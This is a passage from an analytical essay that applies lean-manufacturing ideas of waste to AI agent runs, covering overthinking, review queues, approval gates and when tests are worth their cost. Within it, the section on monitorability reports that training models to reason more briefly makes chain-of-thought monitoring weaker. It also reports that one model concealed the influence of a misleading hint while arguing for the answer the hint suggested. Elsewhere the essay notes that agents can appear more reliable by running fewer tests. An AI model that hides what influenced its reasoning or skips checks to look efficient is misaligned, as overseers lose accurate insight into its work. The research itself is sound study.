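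Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest reasoning level and raising it only after a failure. On every model and benchmark they tried, this did at least as well as always using the highest level. The method requires a reliable way to detect failure, such as a good set of tests, which many tasks outside programming lack.

### Asking for more thought, more options or more features

Users can cause overprocessing through their instructions. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) gave seven models 24 coding tasks and changed only the wording of the request. Instructions to think deeply made the reasoning 1.6 to 2.2 times as long. A judge that was not told which instruction the agent had received counted the hypotheses, pieces of evidence and checks in the reasoning, and none of these typically increased. This excess differs from Kimi-K3's at Max because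 the longer reasoning does not seem to have contained more work.

When told to develop several approaches and choose the best, the agents typically worked out about three additional strategies and then discarded them, and their reasoning grew by a factor of 2.4 to 7.4. Their success rate was 95.2 per cent, compared with 96.5 per cent for the plain request, which left few failures for the instruction to prevent. Few of the tasks depended on a choice of design either, and exploring several solutions, as Toyota's engineers did, would be most likely to help with tasks that do.

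On easy tasks, the same instruction made agents go beyond the scope of the request about three times as often. Only wording that invited a broader scope consistently enlarged the code changes. Unrequested code creates more work than unneeded reasoning, because someone has to review it and may have to maintain it for years. It is also harder to judge with a removal test, because the tests still pass without the extra feature, but a user who likes the feature would not call it waste.

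### Does a second look change the answer?

Much of a model's additional reasoning consists of going back over what it has already concluded. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability $p$. If a second look corrects a wrong answer with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$, accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,c-p\,h.$$

If a model's first answer is right 90 per cent of the time, reviewing it raises accuracy only if the review is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions that require combining several facts. Asking a model to reflect generally helped when most of its candidate answers were wrong, but on questions of medium difficulty it often did harm when half or more were right.

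In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change their answers when they reconsider unprompted. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models, found each candidate answer the model stated, and compared it with the next. More than 90 per cent of the re-examinations left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate used 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

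The return was therefore small but positive. A method that stopped the reasoning early saved 24.5 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, a loss that may be acceptable for homework but not for invoices. The models also re-examined their answers more on the easier problems, where there was less to correct.

Checks on intermediate results find errors more often. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, distinguish rethinking, in which a model changes its approach, from rechecking, in which it verifies something it has already worked out. Between 85 and 95 per cent of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result, so up to 15 per cent may have found a mistake. A short recheck can still be worthwhile if the mistake would have ruined everything after it, and a rule against all rechecking would have removed the useful ones too. The researchers instead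 recorded which kinds of recheck had found errors in the past, and told the model to move on when similar ones had found nothing. This reduced token use by up to 20.3 per cent at about the same accuracy.

Other studies suggest that continued reasoning considerably reduces accuracy. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut reasoning off at successive points and made six models answer from what they had so far. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 points below that peak. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used a similar method, mostly on questions about images. They distinguish verbose overthinking, where the model keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer but still gives it, from harmful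 overthinking, where it ends with a wrong one. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by almost 10 points on average. Ordinary early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

The studies that found these losses made a different comparison from Kang and colleagues, who found a small gain. Guan and colleagues and Caldarella and colleagues use the correct answers to choose the best stopping point, which an agent cannot do. The highest of many measurements is always at least as high as the final one, so some of the 9-point gap would appear by chance even if further reasoning had no effect. Some of the first right answers may also have been lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this because harmful overthinking was more common in open questions (24 per cent) than in multiple choice (11 per cent), where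 guessing is easier. Kang and colleagues start from the model's first answer, whether it is right or wrong, so their figure is the better estimate of what a model would gain or lose by stopping there.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that mid-reasoning changes of direction are rare and generally go with lower accuracy. But a model is more likely to change direction when a problem is going badly, so the change may be a symptom of that trouble. A useful change can also be missing from the final answer, since *AhaPro* (2026) describes reasoning in which a model finds a better intermediate result and then drops it.

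The usefulness of a second look depends partly on training. *ExpThink* (2026) trained a model to reason more briefly. Words such as "wait" and "but" became 78.8 per cent less frequent, and accuracy rose from 50.3 to 52.3 per cent, so most of the hesitation had been unnecessary. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) instead trained small models to check their own solutions, which made them better at finding and correcting errors as they reasoned. Kang and colleagues also found that models trained on solutions with more re-examination scored about four points higher, almost entirely because their first answers were better.

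Most of this evidence comes from small open models answering self-contained questions. A model that rereads its own algebra gets no new information, but an agent can get some by running a test. The low rate of correction is therefore a reason to doubt repeated reflection, but much weaker evidence about the value of external checks.

### Text that a person needs

Lean manufacturing defines value by what the customer wants, and an agent's run can have several customers. The shop owner wants correct invoices, the programmer who approves the repair wants to know why the agent changed that line, and an auditor may want evidence that the agent considered refunds. Under Zeng and colleagues' rules, a sentence that repeats what the agent read ten steps earlier counts as waste, even if the programmer has never seen the file.

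*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines two properties that a person monitoring a model's reasoning needs it to have. Legibility means that a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage means that it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to score both properties from 0 to 4 while training GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty. After 200 training steps, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.480 on difficult science questions and from 3.869 to 3.628 on mathematics.

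The reasoning was still mostly readable, and some of the loss was easy to repair. The researchers trained the model further, rewarding reasoning that made its output easier to predict. On the science questions, this recovered 56 per cent of the lost score while keeping 80 per cent of the token savings. On mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent of the lost score and kept 73 per cent of the savings.

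A judge's score measures how complete the reasoning looks, not how useful it is for oversight. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested its usefulness directly. They trained three small models with three kinds of length pressure, which gave 15 combinations of model and setting, and checked whether a model's reasoning on one question helped an observer predict its answers to similar ones. After training, the reasoning helped less in 11 of the 15 cases, mainly because the models had become less consistent, which no explanation of any length can make up for. In one of the other cases, reasoning became 65 per cent shorter and slightly more informative.

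In a second test, the researchers added something to the question that could sway the answer, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning had to detect the influence. When the influence was the user's own views, detection stayed nearly as good with reasoning up to 70 per cent shorter. When it was a misleading remark in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain answer, the tightest length limit reduced the detection score for one model from 0.87 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model seemed to ignore the remark while making a clinical case for the answer the remark had suggested in 40 per cent of its responses, up from 6 per cent, although admitting the influence would have taken one sentence. The loss in detection depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length.

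Pressure to shorten reasoning can change a model's behaviour as well as its explanations. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that after one shortening method was applied, Qwen3-8B responded safely to 58.8 per cent of harmful requests, down from 68.8 per cent. Their own method, which included safety in the training, shortened reasoning by 19.3 per cent with much smaller losses. Neither this study nor that of Lewis-Lim and colleagues settles how length penalties affect the readability of long agent runs, where a reader has the most to follow.

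Longer text is not always easier to audit either. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) trains models to summarise each stage of their reasoning, and two people who checked 20 of the summaries found only one that missed critical information. A programmer reviewing forty steps would probably prefer the summaries. But it matters how the text is shortened. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), compression that took account of meaning kept the reasoning coherent, while simply deleting tokens destroyed its coherence.

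*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) raises a further doubt about what readers gain from a model's written reasoning. It finds that only a small part of that reasoning has much causal effect on the answer, and that many steps are "decorative". A clear account of how the agent ruled out a problem with refunds may still help the programmer check the code, even if it is a poor record of how the model reached its decision. But an auditor who wants to know what influenced the model needs an accurate record of how it reached that decision.

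A removal test can take these readers into account. Let $M(\tau)$ be how accurately a reviewer judges a run from its record, and let $\tau^{-q}$ be the record without passage $q$. The passage is then waste only if

$$Z(\tau^{-q})=Z(\tau)\qquad\text{and}\qquad M(\tau^{-q})\ge M(\tau).$$

By this rule, a tenth copy of the plan is still waste, as is padding that makes the important passages harder to find. A sentence telling the programmer that refunds use the same rounding function would not count as waste if it helped the programmer judge the repair, even though the agent could have finished without writing it.

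## Waiting: idle time and queues for review

Waiting is time that passes without the task advancing. For example, after the invoice repair is finished, customers still receive wrong invoices until the programmer who needs the agent's explanation finds time to read it.

If nothing overlaps, the clock time of a run has four parts:

$$T=T_{\text{model}}+T_{\text{tools}}+T_{\text{blocked}}+T_{\text{approval}}$$

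An agent run includes time when the model generates text, time when tools run, blocked time when one agent waits for another, and approval time when the run stops until a person approves something. Blocked time and approval time are waiting by definition. Tool time is harder to classify, because the model is idle while a test runs, but the task advances if the agent needs the result. Tool time includes avoidable waiting when a call is queued behind another call that it does not depend on.

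Token counts reflect only the time the model spends generating text. Suppose the model generates text for two minutes in the invoice run, each of the three test runs takes four minutes, and the owner takes three hours to approve the release. The run lasts 194 minutes, and the token count reflects about 1 per cent of that time. If the tests took four seconds each and the owner answered at once, the run would have the same steps and almost the same number of tokens.

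### Where the clock time goes

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) timed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. Between a user's request and the agent's answer, tools took 59.8 per cent of the time and generation 41.0 per cent, presumably with a little overlap. Only 4 per cent of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they made up 85 per cent of all tool time, so speeding up the typical call would hardly shorten a run.

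Gaps between the agent's last action and the user's next message made up 92.3 per cent of total session time. They include reading, thinking, lunch and sleep, so they don't measure approval time. A few sessions left open for days account for most of the gap time. The median session had no such gap, and capping each gap at one hour lowers the share to 64.3 per cent.

Approval time is hard to extract from such logs. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues could compare the full duration of a tool call with the time the tool reported running. The difference was 77.8 of 418.1 hours. Some of that was probably approval time, but it also includes starting the command line and passing results back.

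Other measurements differ widely in how much time they attribute to the model and to tools. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* attributes 71 to 98 per cent of running time to the model, and Abhyankar and colleagues found that planning and reflection took 76 to 96 per cent of one desktop agent's time. But *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that tools took 54 to 73 per cent of the time for every model it tested. Much of this variation probably comes from differences between the tasks. When Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, ran a single agent on 18 long programming tasks, the tools' share ranged from 3.6 to 74.0 per cent.

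The four parts also leave out some time. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the agent and its isolated workspace took 31 to 48 per cent of the total. Time can also be missing because nobody recorded it. *DynAMO* (2026) reports that its first measurements showed no tool time because the researchers had not timed the tools. With simulated delays of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per call, the share of tool time was 9 per cent.

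Waiting sometimes shows up in token and step counts. About a quarter of the Codex calls that Zhu and colleagues timed went to a tool that checks on a running command or sends it input. Each check adds a step, so the step count records waiting as activity. Long gaps also raise the bill, because the provider may discard the cached context. The cache supplied 97.5 per cent of the input after a tool result but only 84.4 per cent after a user's message.

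### The critical path

Suppose an agent has to look up a customer's address, an order and a refund policy, and each look-up takes 10 seconds. One after another they take 30 seconds, but none needs another's result, so the agent could start all three together and finish in 10. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes longest, and no amount of parallel work can make the run shorter than that. Avoidable waiting is therefore

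$$\text{avoidable waiting}=\text{elapsed time}-\text{length of the critical path},$$

or 20 seconds here. If the agent needs the order to know which policy applies, the critical path is 20 seconds long and only 10 seconds are avoidable.

Agents rarely run tool calls in parallel. In 212 recorded runs on very long programming tasks, tool calls took an average of 9,315 seconds per run, and running them in parallel saved only 54 seconds. Fewer than one in ten model responses requested two or more calls. *SPORK* (2026) cites an estimate that only 15 to 25 per cent of calls on two benchmarks could have run alongside the previous call.

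Several agents can divide the work, but dependencies limit them too. If a share $p$ of the work can run in parallel, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up from $n$ agents:

$$S(n)=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}.$$

When half the work can be done in parallel, five agents can finish at most 1.67 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish more than twice as fast.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured blocked time in teams of up to five agents working on sets of twenty small programming tasks. They defined it as the difference between the slowest agent's time and the average in each round. The median was 2.64 seconds when the researchers assigned the tasks and 1.42 seconds when the agents chose their own, because a fast agent could then take over unfinished work. But the teams that chose their own tasks were slower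 overall. Their median speed-up was 0.88, meaning they were slower than a single agent, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned tasks.

The agents that chose their own tasks overwrote each other's files and spent more rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. Those rounds used tokens, so measuring work by token count would include them. Reducing one kind of waiting is therefore a poor goal unless total time also falls.

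### Starting work before anyone knows it is needed

An agent usually chooses its next call only after reading the last result, even when the call doesn't depend on that result. *TomasuLLM* compared what each call read and wrote in one sequence of six calls, and found that the longest chain of dependent calls had only four. The other two calls could have started earlier if they had been known in advance.

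While a tool runs, a smaller model tries to predict the agent's next call, and the system runs that call in a separate copy of the files. If the agent then requests exactly that call, and nothing the call read has changed, the system returns the result without running the call again. Otherwise, it discards the result and runs the call the agent requested.

On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, this made the agent 1.31 times as fast, and it still solved 41.7 per cent of them. Tools had taken 35 per cent of the time, so eliminating that time entirely would have made the agent 1.54 times as fast. In the long programming tasks, the system could use 42 per cent of the drafted calls and discarded about 1.4 for every one it used, so it reduced waiting but increased overproduction.

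Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the guess is right. If the agent needs the call with probability $p$, starting early saves $s$ seconds worth $v$ each, and a discarded call costs $c$, then starting early pays when

$$p\,v\,s>(1-p)\,c.$$

With $p=0.42$, a correct guess has to save time worth at least 1.4 times the cost of a discarded call. Someone in a hurry might accept that for a ten-minute test, but probably not for opening a file, which takes a tenth of a second.

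The three look-ups do not involve this trade-off, because the agent needs all of them. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) also distinguishes parallel calls, which belong to a plan the agent has settled on, from speculative calls, which it may abandon. Some calls are also unsafe to make speculatively, so the system in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) holds back any call with irreversible effects until the agent has committed to it.

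### Little's law and the review queue

A finished change to a program often waits for a person to review it. Little's law connects the number of changes in the system, $L$, with the rate at which they arrive, $\lambda$, and the average time each spends there, $W$:

$$L=\lambda W.$$

If agents submit 30 changes a day and each takes two days to clear, 60 changes are in the system on average, including those under review. This relationship, Little's law, holds for long-run averages whatever order the reviewers work in, provided the queue is not growing. A manager can also use it to estimate the average delay by dividing the number of open changes by the number submitted per day.

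Most of those two days is waiting. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on a change that takes 48 hours to get through review, the change waits for more than 99 per cent of that time. The 60 open changes are also inventory, since someone has paid for them but nobody can use them yet.

If agents start submitting 60 changes a day and each still takes two days, the number of changes in the system doubles to 120. To keep it at 60, reviewers would have to clear each change in one day. If they can finish only 40 a day, the backlog grows by 20 every day and the average delay keeps growing.

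### How faster tasks can lengthen the wait

Reviewers can also face longer queues when the average task takes them less time. Bartolucci and Vivo show this with a model in which tasks arrive at random and a single team handles them one at a time. The average wait before the team starts a task is

$$W_q=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the average human time per task, $\rho=\lambda\tau$ is the share of time the team is busy, and $c^2$ is the variance of the human time divided by $\tau^2$. A few very long tasks raise $c^2$ and hold up everything behind them.

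In their example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation ($c^2=0.10$). With AI, a person reviews each draft for half an hour, but 15 per cent of the drafts have errors that the reviewer misses and that later take long to repair. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but $c^2$ rises to 1.25. Putting these values into the formula gives the following times in minutes.

| Tasks arriving in ten hours | Wait by hand | Wait with AI | Wait plus work by hand | Wait plus work with AI |
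|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 68 | 63 |
| 5 | 33 | 42 | 93 | 93 |
| 9 | 297 | 187 | 357 | 238 |

AI lengthens the wait when fewer than about 7.6 tasks arrive in ten hours. At higher rates, a team working by hand is so close to its capacity that the time AI saves matters more than the occasional long repair.

Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI can make each task faster and still make the workflow less responsive. The example supports this for the wait before work starts, but much less for the total time, which includes the work itself. In total, the AI route is at most about a minute slower at any arrival rate, and it is often faster. The slowdown would be larger only if the savings were smaller or the repairs worse.

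Their model also implies that a busy team should check less, because each minute of review delays every task behind it. A reviewer should examine a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds

$$\pi^\star=\frac{\theta}{\kappa K},$$

where $\theta$ is the cost that an hour of review imposes on the queue, $\kappa$ measures how quickly review finds errors, and $K$ is the cost of an error that escapes. In one example, a riskier mix of drafts takes more of the team's time, and the resulting congestion raises the threshold from 11 to 33 per cent. The reviewer therefore lets more doubtful drafts through just when they have become more common.

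### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) between January 2024 and April 2026. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

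After the order, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than other changes to get from first human review to acceptance, controlling for author, month and size. They did not go through more rounds of revision. The comparison is observational, and AI-written changes may have been harder to review in ways that size does not capture.

Company-wide delays rose and then fell. At the peak, one change in ten took more than 66 hours from first commit (the first saved version of the code) to acceptance. The later fall came as fewer changes went through human review. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Faster human review was not the reason for the improvement. Among changes on which a person wrote comments, the slowest tenth still took more than 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase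 in volume.

This would count as less waste if measured by average delay, although the company had partly replaced the check that caused the delay. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and automated review may have caught some of the errors that people would have found.

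A long delay does not show that anyone is checking carefully, either. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to open-source projects. Between their earlier and later reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments per review fell by about a fifth between their first and last reviews. The most likely explanation is that changes spent longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time on each, but the records do not directly measure reading time, and the agents' code may have improved.

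### Approval before an irreversible action

Suppose the invoice agent has fixed the rounding fault and is ready to email corrected invoices to 400 customers. It asks the owner for approval, which the owner gives three hours later without changing anything. The delay leaves the customers with the wrong invoices for three more hours. They would have received the same emails sooner without the wait, so the wait would count as wasted under a removal test.

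The same test would count the wait for every approved request as waste, but the owner cannot know beforehand which requests to refuse, and some actions, such as sending 400 emails, cannot be undone. The wait is part of a safeguard, so it is necessary non-value-adding work as long as the errors it prevents would do more harm than the delay.

Not all of the three-hour wait contributes to safety. If the request sat unseen until the owner spent five minutes reading it, a notification could have removed most of the delay without weakening the check. The agent could also have asked earlier and prepared the emails while it waited, though they would have been overproduction if the owner had refused.

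Requiring approval for every action is much harder to justify. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of about a million sampled tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, someone who approves every call reviews about 125 calls for each irreversible one. The estimate relies on Claude's own labels, and a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it.

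By default, Claude Code asks for approval of each action. New users let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so many of them seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action. Watching adds no routine delay, but it can't stop an email that the agent has already sent.

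People who keep approval prompts turned on may stop reading them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests when they were tired or short of time. An approval given in two seconds scores better on waiting time than one given after five minutes of reading, but it may provide no protection. To tell the two apart, the harness would have to record when the person opened each request, when they answered it, and how often they refused.

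## When a verification step is worth its cost

Human approval of an agent's actions and the tests an agent runs on its own work are both forms of inspection. Operations management has never fully settled whether inspection is waste. The Lean Enterprise Institute counts even weld inspection as *muda* (waste), though of the unavoidable kind. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan from 1950, wanted companies to stop depending on inspection and build in quality from the start, which is the third point in the Deming Institute's *Deming's 14 Points for Management*.

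Yet Toyota, whose system exists to eliminate waste, stops its production line when a defect appears. Toyota calls this practice *jidoka*, loosely translated as "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects something abnormal stops itself, and a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to stop the line. The idea began with the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, who founded the Toyota Group. Toyota's *Section 1. The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* describes a loom that shut down as soon as a thread broke. This reduced the amount of flawed cloth and let one operator run several looms, because nobody had to watch them constantly.

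When a production line stops, everyone on it is idle, which Ohno would have called waiting. Toyota accepts the delay because otherwise someone further along would find the problem.

Deming and Toyota disagree less than they seem to. Deming objected to mass inspection, which sorts good products from bad ones without changing the process that makes the bad ones. The loom's check happens during the fault and takes almost no effort per thread. Deming also didn't think that removing inspectors improves quality. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) mentions a company that "reduced" its defects by eliminating eight out of ten inspectors, and says this works until customers return the defective products with claims. An agent can similarly reduce its number of failed tests by running fewer tests.

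### Prevention, appraisal and failure costs

Quality managers compare the cost of checking with the cost of defects. Basu (2023), in *Quality and Operational Excellence*, credits Armand Feigenbaum with dividing these costs into four categories in 1956. These categories apply fairly easily to an agent's run.

| Cost | What it pays for | Example from the invoice repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keeping errors from arising | The owner attaches an invoice that shows the wrong total |
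| Appraisal | Finding out whether the work is correct | The agent tests its first edit |
| Internal failure | Correcting errors before delivery | The agent edits the file again and retests it |
| External failure | Dealing with errors after delivery | The owner finds and repairs a fault the agent left behind |

The harm and extra work caused by defects found after delivery don't appear in the agent's trajectory, so an agent that skips its tests seems to save the effort of both the tests and the repairs they would have led to.

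Some industry evidence suggests that appraisal reduces external failures. Quality Magazine reports a survey, published in 2007, in which companies that spent more on appraisal had lower external failure costs, and companies that spent more on prevention had lower internal and external failure costs. This pattern makes sense because a check catches a defect at the factory, before it reaches the customer, but somebody still has to repair it. The survey shows only a correlation, and just a third of the organisations tracked these costs systematically.

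Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes a "Verification Tax" for software agents, which is the cost of automated testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. Bhati warns against simply minimising this ratio, since skipping tests would lower it. The formula omits the cost of failures after release, which checks are supposed to reduce. An agent that reasons for longer before producing the same code would also lower its ratio, because its generation cost would rise.

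### Deming's rule: inspect all or none

Deming worked out when a factory should inspect the parts it buys. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule, which comes from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let $p$ be the share of parts that are defective, $k_1$ the cost of inspecting one part, $k_2$ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part, and $k$ the cost of a replacement part. The average cost per part is then

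$$\text{inspect all: } k_1+pk,\qquad\qquad \text{inspect none: } p\,(k_2+k).$$

The replacement cost $pk$ is the same either way, so inspecting every part is cheaper when $p>k_1/k_2$, and inspecting none is cheaper when $p<k_1/k_2$. Inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper than the better of these two options, because every part carries the same risk and so the same choice is best for each.

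In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and repairing a television cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1 per cent of circuits were defective. The actual share was 0.015 per cent, so the company lost almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 per television with 60 circuits. In a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked every one.

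The rule assumes that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, and that a defective part always makes the product fail that test. It therefore compares only finding a defect early with finding it late, and leaves out the case where no one finds it. But after an agent runs its last test and declares a task finished, there is often no further test.

The rule also assumes that the share of defects is stable. Papadakis, an engineer who specialised in inspection, applied it to several manufacturing processes and found that some needed full inspection indefinitely because they never became reliable enough to do without it. An agent's error rate can change with every new model, harness or type of task. Even a factory that doesn't routinely inspect parts has to check some of them to know whether its supplier has got worse.

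The cost of letting a defect through is the hardest to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts Deming's formula but points out that this cost is mainly damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. The cost also grows the further a defect travels before anyone notices it.

### The rule for an agent's check

Deming's rule treats inspection as perfect, but an agent's tests can miss errors. Let $p$ be the chance that the work contains an error, $d$ the chance that the check detects an error if there is one, and $c$ the cost of the check. Suppose an error costs $r$ to correct now and $X$ if it comes to light later. The expected costs are

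$$\text{no check: } pX,\qquad\qquad \text{check: } c+p\,d\,r+p\,(1-d)\,X.$$

Subtracting one from the other, and writing $L=X-r$ for the loss avoided by finding the error now, gives the condition under which a check is worth its cost:

$$p\times d\times L>c.$$

With perfect detection, $d=1$, this is Deming's rule again.

Suppose an agent's edit has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and a test detects 80 per cent of errors. An error found later adds 50 more steps than one found now, and the test takes 2 steps. The test saves $0.10\times0.8\times50=4$ steps on average and uses 2, so the agent should run it.

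But the test finds an error in only 8 per cent of runs. In the other 92 per cent, either the edit was correct or the test missed the error, and the trajectory contains two steps that changed nothing. A fixed removal test would label them redundant. Anyone who judges the runs one at a time will conclude that the test was wasted in 92 per cent of them, although always running it saves twice the effort it takes.

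An evaluator can therefore judge a check's value only over many runs. Ten are too few, because this test has a 43 per cent chance of finding nothing in ten runs. Over a hundred runs it takes 200 steps and saves 400 on average, but there is still about a 4 per cent chance that it catches fewer than the four errors it needs to break even. When the test catches an error, the evaluator can't see how many steps that error would have wasted, so $L$ has to be estimated from runs in which an error got through. The evaluator can estimate $d$ separately by planting known errors in correct code and counting how many the tests find.

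The inequality also gives a break-even error rate, $c/(dL)$, which is 5 per cent in the example. Unlike purchased parts, which all carry the same risk, an agent's edits vary in risk, so it may be right to test every change to the rounding code but no spelling corrections in comments.

The result depends heavily on whose losses count. In the earlier comparison of two invoice runs, a step cost about 5 cents, and the owner spent $25 worth of time on a fault that the shorter run left behind. A one-step test that catches 80 per cent of such faults pays for itself when more than one edit in 400 is wrong. If only the agent's own steps count, a final check can never be worthwhile, because the agent takes no steps afterwards and $L$ is therefore zero.

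Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check flags correct work with probability $f$, and investigating each false alarm costs $F$, the condition becomes

$$p\,d\,L>c+(1-p)\,f\,F.$$

If the test in the example wrongly flags one correct edit in ten, and each false alarm sends the agent on a 20-step search for a fault, the false alarms add 1.8 steps on average. The test then uses 3.8 steps on average, nearly as many as it saves. Deming listed unreliable tests, and the needless retesting they cause, among the faults that managers have to correct because workers cannot.

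### Fresh, repeated and independent checks

A passed test lowers the chance that an error remains. By Bayes' rule, the new chance is

$$p'=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}=\frac{0.02}{0.92}\approx 2.2\text{ per cent}.$$

The value of another check then depends on what it examines and how. A fresh check examines work that has changed since the last one, such as when the invoice agent retests the code after its second edit. A repeated check runs the same test on the same code. An independent check uses a different method, so it can find errors that the earlier test missed.

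| Next check, after one test has passed | Chance of an error it could look for | Chance of detecting it | Average saving in steps | Cost in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated: same test, same code | 2.2% | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Independent: different test, same code | 2.2% | 80% | 0.9 | 2 |
| Fresh: same test, after a new edit | 10% | 80% | 4 | 2 |

The repeated test is wasted no matter how serious an error would be, unless the test gives varying results. The independent test isn't worth two steps here, but it would be if a remaining error were worse than wasting about 115 steps. An error could easily be that bad if the agent were about to email corrected invoices to 400 customers.

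The table assumes that the different test is independent. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the shop rounds prices before it applies discounts. It will write code that does this and a test that checks for it, and the test will pass. Tests that an agent writes for its own code are therefore likely to have a lower $d$ than you would expect from their number.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

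Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Six models produced 3,000 of these runs by each attempting all 500 tasks in a simple harness whose only tool was a command line. The standard instructions recommended testing unusual cases but let the agent decide whether and how to do so. A program searched the trajectories for new Python test files.

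| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a test file | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 came within 2.6 percentage points of Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark while hardly ever writing a test file. An agent can therefore do well without them, but this comparison doesn't isolate what the tests contributed, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing runs of the same model is not conclusive either. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 84.9 per cent of the tasks it resolved and 79.7 per cent of those it didn't. Across all the models, agents that wrote tests ran them more often on unresolved tasks (6.45 times on average) than on resolved ones (4.82), probably because difficult tasks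 lead to more testing.

Many of the test files contained few checks. A test normally contains assertions, which are statements that report a failure if a condition is false. In the tasks it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 5 assertions and 20 statements that only printed a value from the running program. The other models that regularly wrote tests also printed more than they asserted. Printed values can help an agent understand unfamiliar code, so these files may have been useful even when they detected no errors.

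For the remaining 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions, telling two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none.

| Model and instruction | Tasks in which it started or stopped writing test files | Tasks resolved, before / after | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2% | 359 / 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8% | 371 / 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
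| Kimi K2 Thinking, write none | 68.0% | 317 / 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write none | 74.6% | 300 / 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, while token use changed significantly for every model except Gemini. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 new tasks and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

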